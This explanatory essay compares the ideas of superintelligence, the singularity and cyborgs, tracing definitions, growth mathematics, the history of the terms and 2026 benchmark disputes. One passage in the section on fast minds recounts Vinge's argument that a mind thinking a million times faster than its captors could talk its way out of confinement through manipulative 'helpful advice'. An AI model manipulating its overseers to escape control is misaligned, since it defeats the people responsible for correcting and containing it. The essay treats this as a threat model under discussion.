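# Superintelligence, the Singularity and Cyborgs: What Each Idea Claims and How They Differ

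## What kind of thing does each word name?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The technological singularity, usually just "the singularity", is a point or period at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot go on as before. A cyborg, short for cybernetic organism, is a living body with artificial components that take part in its own regulation or functioning. (Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.)

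Superintelligence is a level of ability, the singularity is an event or a pattern of change in history, and a cyborg is a kind of body. The three appear together in fiction and forecasts, and they are easy to mistake for stages of a single story.

A superintelligent machine would design better experiments than the best biologist, prove theorems that defeat the best mathematician, and be just as far ahead in law, engineering and novel writing. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites chess programs that already played better than almost all humans, but such a program is not a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. The definition doesn't specify a date or a speed of development, so an intellect that took two centuries to build would qualify just as much as one that appeared overnight. The word can mean either the level of ability ("superintelligence") or anything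 that has reached it ("a superintelligence"), much as "genius" can mean a gift or a person.

A decade that changes life more than the last thousand years did would be a singularity. In those thousand years, most of humanity left farming, lifespans more than doubled, and messages that once took months began to arrive in less than a second. If ten years brought more change than that, a school curriculum or a thirty-year mortgage would make little sense, since both depend on the future resembling the present. Writers disagree about what would cause such a decade and which feature of it to call the singularity. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on the risks of AI, warns that people have used the term inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) now seldom use it. Technology executives still do, and in July 2026 Sam Altman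 of OpenAI and Elon Musk both claimed that the singularity had arrived.

Cyborgs are much more ordinary. A person with a cochlear implant is one, by the definition above. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, a processor converts it into a pattern of electrical pulses, and electrodes in the inner ear pass the pulses to the auditory nerve. The device does work that the ear no longer can, which lets the wearer hear but doesn't make them more intelligent.

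The three words name different kinds of thing, so different questions suit them. It makes sense to ask when a singularity began, but it is odd to ask that about a level of ability such as superintelligence. Asking which parts are artificial makes sense only for a cyborg. It follows that the definitions alone do not connect any of the three to the others. The claim that superintelligence will bring about a singularity is a claim about cause and effect, and it needs evidence. Some writers do include the connection in their definition of the singularity. For Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and fast progress without it would produce only a glut of technical riches. On the wider definition, a large enough glut might count as a singularity.

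### Human-level AI, amplification, interfaces and emulation

Human-level AI is a machine about as capable as a typical human across most intellectual work. Many people call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define AGI more broadly as artificial intelligence that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, which would include superintelligence. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the two levels. People disagree about how far apart they are. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, there was little doubt that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make two separate claims, that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman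 AI will follow.

Intelligence amplification means raising human ability with tools, interfaces or implants instead of building a separate machine mind. Vinge used the phrase broadly enough to include every improvement in people's access to information. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good 1993 workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to see what they could do together that neither could do alone. Amplification overlaps with the idea of the cyborg, but the two differ. A lawyer with a search engine has amplified her intelligence without any artificial parts, while a pacemaker is an artificial part that helps run a man's heart but does nothing for his reasoning.

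A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. In a typical medical use, surgeons place electrodes over or in the part of the brain that controls movement, and a computer learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. A paralysed patient can then steer a cursor by trying to move a hand. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second, a tiny rate for a computer network, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. Success at restoring a lost ability is only weak evidence that such a device could give someone an ability no human has had.

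Whole brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal is to scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer. The result is also called an upload, and nobody has made one from a human brain. An upload would fit awkwardly among the three main ideas. It would have a human mind's abilities and possibly a human's memories, but it would not be a cyborg because it would have no living body. At first it would be no more intelligent than the person whose brain was scanned, though a faster computer would let it think faster.

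### Two kinds of fast growth

Arguments about the singularity often depend on the shape of a curve, and two shapes are easy to confuse because both rise more and more steeply on a chart.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. For example, if savings at a fixed interest rate double in ten years, they double again in the next ten, and so on. The balance eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no year on the curve is special.

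In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. An example is a bank account whose interest rate rises in proportion to its balance, so twice the money earns twice the rate. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes five, the third two and a half, and so on. These times add up to twenty years, so in theory the balance becomes infinite at the end of year twenty.

| Balance, as a multiple of the start | Years needed, exponential | Years needed, hyperbolic |
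|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| 1,048,576 | 200 | 20, less about ten minutes |

The two accounts reach the same figure at the end of the first decade, so someone looking only at the start and end of that decade could not tell them apart.

Growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. If the first doubling took a year, the next half a year, then a third, then a quarter, growth would speed up forever without reaching a date at which it becomes infinite, because that series of fractions has no finite sum. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbolic formula must fail before its date, however well it fits the earlier years.

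In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance by shooting off to infinity. Fisher and Severini note that the technological term is borrowed from mathematics and physics. They describe the original idea as the point where exponential progress approaches "something resembling a vertical limit", which is a fair account of how people have talked, although a hyperbolic curve has a vertical limit and an exponential one does not. Popular versions of the idea use both curves, and AISafety.info adds a "double-exponential" version, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but the curve still stays finite at every date. Anyone who dates a singularity from an exponential trend has to choose the height on the curve at which life counts as transformed, because the mathematics does not supply one.

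### Where the words came from

The main works, in order of date:

- 1958: Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on the mathematician and computing pioneer, recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".
- 1960: Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and space*, coined "cyborg" for a human whose bodily controls artificial devices would extend, so that he could live in space.
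- 1965: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and argued that it could therefore design even better machines.
- 1983: Vinge wrote an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that he later listed, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, as his first attempt in print at the Singularity.
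- 1993: Vinge's longer essay predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after.
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, projected exponential trends in technology forward in *The Singularity Is Near* to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence, which Fisher and Severini report he expected in the mid-2040s.
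- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in *Superintelligence* how a superintelligent machine might emerge, how it would behave and how it could threaten humanity.

The 1958 sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation with von Neumann, though it is often treated as von Neumann's own. Ulam published it the year after von Neumann's death and did not say when the conversation took place. Vinge, who quoted it, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

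Each of these starting points had precursors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, lists a 1951 remark by the mathematician Alan Turing that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and dates Good's first description of the runaway process to 1959. Fisher and Severini go back further, to the American historian Henry Adams. Adams started with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended his "Law of Acceleration" to thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

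"Cyborg" has a separate origin in space medicine. Manfred Clynes, a designer of physiological instruments, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, both worked at Rockland State Hospital in Orangeburg, New York. They first presented their idea in May 1960 at a San Antonio symposium on the psychology and physiology of space flight, sponsored by the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, and published their article in the journal *Astronautics* that September. They worried that an astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would become a slave to the machine. They argued that automatic devices should look after his body and leave him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

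Good's paper reverses this division of labour and has the machine do the thinking. Good listed the Atlas Computer Laboratory as one of his two addresses, beside Trinity College, Oxford, and opened by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge based his case on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also drew on the experience of his fellow science-fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead and now found that careful extrapolation ran into the unknowable much sooner. NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored the symposium for which he wrote the 1993 essay, but its argument does not involve keeping people alive in space.

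The two histories meet in Vinge's essay, which named four possible sources of superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks together with their users, biological improvements to the human brain, and interfaces so intimate that their users might reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. A person who became superhuman through an implanted interface would be a cyborg, although Clynes and Kline had not proposed anything like this. Twelve years later, Kurzweil went further and described the singularity itself as the joining of human and machine intelligence.

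## What would count as a superintelligence?

A definition of superintelligence must specify how many fields the intellect must excel in and how far ahead of people it must be. Good was as strict as possible about the number of fields. His ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", so failing to outdo even one mathematician or comedian would disqualify it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) relaxed this slightly, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best humans "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition in his 2014 book, which Wikipedia quotes, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Read literally, the later wording would include a machine that far outdoes ordinary people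 but only matches experts, though Bostrom is unlikely to have meant that.

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, defines three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "superintelligence" as another name for AI++. The published paper defines all three terms, but a critic who heard Chalmers give a talk on the subject complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that he had refused to define any of them.

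| Definition | Fields | Lead over humans |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Far beyond any human |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 1998 | Practically every field | Much smarter than the best human brains |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds humans |
| Chalmers's AI+ | One overall measure | Above the most intelligent human |
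| Chalmers's AI++ | One overall measure | As far above that human as that human is above a mouse |

Suppose a company builds a machine that is far better than the best specialists in every science, in law, in engineering and in negotiation, but no funnier than the average person. It meets both of Bostrom's definitions, because humour is only one field among many, but not Good's, because any competent comedian is better at that intellectual activity. It is surely AI+ in Chalmers's terms, but if it is only about as far ahead of the best biologist as she is ahead of her graduate students, it is nowhere near AI++.

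The mouse standard is hard to apply. A mouse can't do algebra at all, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a mouse and an algebraist. Chalmers acknowledges the difficulty, pointing out that if one intelligence measure supports his argument that AI+ will lead to AI++, a rescaled version (a logarithmic one, perhaps) will almost certainly fail to support it. As one remedy, he considers defining AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, on a measure that fits our intuitions. Existing tests don't provide such a measure. IQ scores place people relative to a population, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times as much intelligence as a score of 100.

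### Fast minds, large groups and better minds

Bostrom's 2014 book says a superintelligence could take three forms, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

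A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a subjective year in 31.6 seconds. It would experience a thousand years in about eight and three-quarter hours, slightly longer than a typical working day. Bostrom is less exact when he says a dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet for a mind running at ten thousand times human speed. A cup falls from chest height in about half a second, which would feel like a little under an hour and a half to that mind.

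A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would not speed up work that depends on the outside world by the same amount. It would wait about 19,000 subjective years for a cell culture that takes a week to grow. Its advantage would be greatest in mathematics, programming and other work that needs few experiments.

Nobody knows whether a factor of a million is realistic. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* reaches it by assuming brain-like circuitry that runs at billions of clock cycles per second and completes a thought in about a thousand cycles. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* warns against comparing a chip's clock, which runs at about a billion cycles per second, with synapses, which typically fire between 1 and 100 times per second, because a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle. Nvidia's A100 processor reads from or writes to its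 fast local memory only about once every thirty cycles, and a thought would presumably take many such steps in sequence.

Vinge called this kind of fast-thinking mind weakly superhuman, and he used it to argue that nobody could safely keep one locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few subjective years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors. Vinge guessed that such a mind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 subjective years.

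Vinge's "strong superhumanity" requires more than faster thinking, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind on very fast hardware and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours, but it would presumably still lack human understanding. Vinge allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind might change this. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, in which minds are only faster, and that people would make better guesses about the world after the singularity by thinking about the strong one.

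Bostrom's quality superintelligence is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. In the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define it as a mind that thinks at least as fast as a typical person's and is "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares the gap between such a mind and ours to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the one between people with and without a particular mental capacity.

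A person with a pencil and unlimited time and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program, including that of a quality superintelligence. A dog could not, so the comparison with the dog is too harsh on humans in principle. The system would still have more than speed over the person, who would not understand the steps. In practice, the person would also die long before finishing the first answer, and a method that takes a billion years is no more useful than no method.

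A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present cognitive system across many very general domains. It is best at work that can be divided among many minds working at once, and it improves by adding minds or organising them better. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects and because a single brain does much better than they do in many fields, such as real-time conversation. The 2014 category loosens the idea of what an intellect is, but it still excludes them because a collective superintelligence has to outperform the organisations that already exist.

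Adding more minds helps less than one might hope. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter claimed, based on his own unpublished counts, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If either explanation is right, a million extra minds might produce far less than a million times as much science.

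Bostrom says the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do well itself. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually create the others. This assumes the starting mind is already capable enough to build the others, and a dog's mind would not be, even if it ran much faster.

Chalmers stipulates that greater speed, with no other relevant change, is not greater intelligence. If an emulation of an average adult ran a million times faster than the original, Bostrom would class it as a speed superintelligence and Vinge as weakly superhuman, but Chalmers would class it only as AI, the lowest of his levels.

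### Legg and Hutter's measure

Comparing a person, an emulation and a data centre full of programs requires a measure that applies to all of them. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for common features in ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is any situation, problem or game the agent might face. Nobody can explain a goal in words to a rat, or to a machine without language, so Legg and Hutter expressed every goal as a reward, as animal trainers do. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward.

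Their formula is a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its whole future, a number between 0 and 1.
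- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, its total score.

As a toy example, suppose there are only two environments, one with a three-bit program (weight 1/8) and one with a ten-bit program (weight 1/1,024). An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.1125. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and the full reward of 1 in the complex one scores about 0.0635, so it ranks lower.

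Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. As the toy example suggests, someone might object that skill at running a hospital would count for almost nothing, because simulating that task would take an enormously long program. In the formula's defence, the sum also includes a vast number of fairly simple environments, and an agent is unlikely to do well across them without a general ability to learn.

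Nobody can compute the score because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that reproduces an environment, and no general method can compute K. Trying every program, from the shortest upwards, doesn't work because some may run forever without producing the right output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever halt. A tester can therefore show that an environment has a program of a certain length, but in general can't rule out a shorter one. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and a change of only twenty bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. Even if the tester knew every K, there would still be infinitely many environments to test.

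In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe the measure as a variant of an ordering from the theory of AIXI, a mathematical agent that is provably optimal. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build the top-ranked agent. The formula shows that "more intelligent than a human" can have an exact meaning for any kind of agent, but it doesn't set the score at which an agent would count as superintelligent.

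### What the definitions leave open

The definitions set no date, so a failed forecast doesn't invalidate them. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his 1965 definition is still just as usable. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but that date is not part of his definition.

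How quickly a superintelligence would arrive is also an open question. In his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a scenario in which a machine rewrites itself into a radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours, but he allowed for a more gradual transition. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be pivotal either way.

Bostrom's definition explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Chalmers takes a similar position, measuring intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave. This lets him set aside the argument by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that even a working emulation of a brain might have no mind. He does so because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

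The definitions don't specify goals either. A superintelligence could aim to cure malaria or to count grains of sand. Legg and Hutter's formula does involve goals, but the environments supply them as rewards, and the agent's score reflects how well it would pursue any of them. Chalmers adopts the working assumption that AI systems will have values of some kind, but concedes that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. He also discusses the possibility of building an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, though he doubts that people would stop there.

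Definitions differ on whether a superintelligence must be a machine. Good's requires one, but Bostrom's would cover a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue". Chalmers counts a brain with computational implants as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced human could be an AI+.

### Is there a single scale?

Calling a machine "more intelligent than" people seems to assume that intelligence is one quantity, like height. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of nuts is better than any person at that task, but this doesn't make it superintelligent.

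Psychologists have long had a version of this argument, which *Universal Intelligence* reviews. Louis Thurstone divided the mind into seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford proposed 120 categories, later 150. Charles Spearman argued for a single general ability, which he called g, citing evidence that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Many psychologists now put g at the top of a hierarchy, with specialised abilities below it, so a person can have both a high g and an unusually good ear for music.

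But the evidence for g comes from people. Chalmers accepts that a machine might have some of the abilities that are correlated in humans without having the others, as chess programs do.

Kelly's objection is a bigger problem for some definitions than for others. Chalmers's mouse comparison needs a scale of intelligence on which distances are meaningful. Good's definition doesn't need one, because a machine that beats everyone at everything is ahead however the fields are weighted. Bostrom's "virtually all" needs only rough agreement about which fields are important enough to count. The objection is strongest when a machine is far ahead in some fields and far behind in others, because its overall ranking then depends on how the fields are weighted.

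Chalmers avoids the word "intelligence" and argues instead from some capacity, G, that helps to create more of itself. His argument requires that a system with more G than its maker can build systems with proportionately more G again, that people can create something with more G than they have, and that some other capacity we care about, H, goes up when G goes up far enough. If all this holds, and nothing such as a war or a ban interrupts the process, G will rise far beyond the human level and H will rise with it. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

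This is a good reply to the charge that the argument rests on a meaningless word. But the argument now depends on a correlation between G and H, and Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question". He finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He adds that G need not bring H directly, because it is enough if systems with more G are better at creating systems that have H. A brilliant programmer who is bad at diplomacy might still write a program that is good at it. Even so, the argument leads only to systems that are far beyond us in particular capacities. To reach Bostrom's "virtually all domains", G would have to correlate with a very wide range of capacities.

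### Where the systems of 2026 stand

Present systems are hard to rank because their abilities are uneven. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. That range is probably beyond any one mathematician. The model still states falsehoods as fact, though how often is less clear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a *Fortune* reporter compared saved copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The published hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes such errors, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

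The argument over whether Astra has general intelligence mostly concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC benchmarks grew out of a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) summarises it as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and to solve novel problems that a system was neither designed nor trained for. By this definition, a machine that knew everything but learned slowly would not be very intelligent.

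At least two people without special training have solved each game. When the benchmark appeared earlier in 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two later models failed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tended to commit confidently to a false theory of the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced many hypotheses, including correct ones, but couldn't commit to them. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then treated the game as Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

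Astra did far better, but its score depended on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7%. With an adapter that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions, it scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of a game.

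OpenAI's announcement uses the 99.9% figure and claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web treats 62.7% as the result that the benchmark supports. One argument for the higher figure is that human players remember what they have tried, so a test that discards the model's earlier reasoning may understate what it can do. Bostrom's definition also supports counting the memory adapter as part of the system, since it would accept a network of computers as one intellect. But the adapter suits OpenAI's models, so a score obtained with it is a poor basis for comparing Astra with its rivals. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, will publish both kinds of result from now on. It says of Astra that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

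Even the higher score would not make Astra a superintelligence on any of the definitions above. ARC Prize compares Astra's efficiency with that of the median tester, whereas Good, Bostrom in 1998 and Chalmers in defining AI+ all set the standard at the best humans. The games also don't test general wisdom or social skills, which Bostrom included in his 1998 definition. It is harder to say whether Astra is AI in Chalmers's sense, meaning at least as intelligent as an average human. Someone who gives heavy weight to research mathematics, which most people can't do, could reasonably say yes, while someone who cares more about learning unfamiliar tasks without a special adapter could just as reasonably say no.

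## What does "the singularity" mean?

If a bank account grows hyperbolically, its balance after t years might be 20/(20 − t) times the first deposit. The balance grows toward infinity as t approaches 20, and at t = 20 the formula requires division by zero and has no value. That point is a singularity in the mathematical sense. At t = 21 the formula gives −20, which would mean a debt of 20 times the first deposit. This negative balance comes from using the formula beyond the point where it describes the account.

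Physicists use "singularity" for a place where spacetime breaks down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) adds that people often picture such a place as an edge of spacetime, though this picture is hard to make precise. The best-known example is at the centre of a black hole, where in theory matter has infinite density and zero volume, according to Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*. The event horizon is a different part of the black hole, a surface that hides the interior because no light can escape from inside it. Someone falling in would cross the horizon in a finite time, according to the LibreTexts physics textbook.

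People who talk about a technological singularity borrow two images, the point where a formula fails in mathematics and the blocked view into a black hole. Vinge used the black hole in a 1983 article for *Omni*, writing that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the article in its *Singularity* entry.) Strictly, the horizon blocks the view, not the center, which is why this idea became known as the "event horizon". In 1998, replying to critics, Vinge used the mathematical image. He said he had meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he thought that this suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness.

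### From von Neumann to Vinge

In the conversation that Ulam recalled, the singularity was a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam does not mention thinking machines in that sentence. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's worry that science might lose its appeal and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". That worry is about a change in what people care about, so it assumes that human minds will still be around. This gives some support to Vinge's view that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, although one paraphrased sentence is weak evidence.

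Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. For example, the function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at x = 0. At x = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at x = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. The two sides move even further apart closer to zero, and if x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to every value. The function therefore doesn't approach any single value as x gets closer to zero. Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians and would have known this, but "essential" is also an ordinary word, and nobody can now say which sense von Neumann intended or whether the adjective was his.

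Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. This approach worked well for the Second World War but failed afterwards, when he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. A singularity is a point to which analytic continuation can't extend a function, so the word would have suited his way of forecasting.

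Vinge said in a 2001 interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that he had first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He agreed with von Neumann that progress would lead to something unknowable, but for a different reason. He said that once technology creates something smarter than people, the creative impetus no longer comes from us.

Other people soon left Vinge's reason out of their accounts. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character credits the idea to Vinge but describes it as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. That description is much closer to what von Neumann seems to have meant.

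Vinge thought the best comparison for the singularity was the appearance of human beings. Most animals adapt to a problem little faster than natural selection allows. A person can imagine several ways across a river, reject the dangerous ones and try the best of the rest in less than a minute. Vinge thought that machines able to run such mental trials much faster than a brain would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the lower animals.

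The four routes in his 1993 essay all lead to superhuman intelligence, but only one of them requires a machine that thinks by itself:

- **Computers.** Most people have this route in mind when they talk about the singularity.
- **Networks with their users.** Vinge thought that the internet was advancing faster than any of the other ways of amplifying intelligence that he listed, and might bring on the singularity before anything else.
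- **Human-computer interfaces.** Vinge expected this route to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since humans come with the hardest problems already solved.
- **Biology.** Improving the human brain itself depends less on better computer hardware than the other three routes do.

Five years later, on a mailing list, Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. The first was a very fast transition through finely distributed computer systems. The second was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into something like a single organism.

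By then Vinge had reduced his concept to two claims. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would make further progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This excludes some dramatic futures, such as one with advanced nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) but no superintelligence. Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring about a singularity. He expected tools and design problems to become too complex for human engineers, and progress to level off.

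### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted the word's many uses into three schools of thought in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded. For each school, he described a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
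| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ from the past in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind can know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky himself |

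The core claims are compatible. If change is speeding up, the technology for improving intelligence should arrive sooner than people would guess from the last few decades. Smarter minds would then develop technology faster, and the world they shaped would probably be stranger than one that only had better gadgets.

The strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky showed with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose someone in 2007 used it to predict the chips of 2099. That is 46 doublings, or about 70 trillion times as many transistors. Suppose also that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2050 and takes over chip design. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody in 2007 could know what such designers would build, so the figure for 2099 is worthless. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the figure is too low,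 because designers who think at the speed of transistors would improve chips faster than human engineers and pass the 70-trillion-fold increase long before 2099.

These two objections to the curve also conflict with each other. Anyone who expects minds to improve themselves rapidly until they reach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do, and under the strong event-horizon claim such predictions are impossible.

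In a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan argued that engineers already use each generation of chips to design the next, so the historical curve includes some of this feedback. He saw no reason why automating the last human part of the work should turn exponential growth into an explosion. But his argument supports a smooth curve only if the human part was not what limited the speed of progress.

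Yudkowsky refused to count every use of the word "singularity" as a school of thought. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had once defined it as the time when technological progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He objected that this definition picks out a date without any argument for why it matters. He was harsher about "apocalyptism", his name for the vague belief that some huge event is coming, which he thought people picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles.

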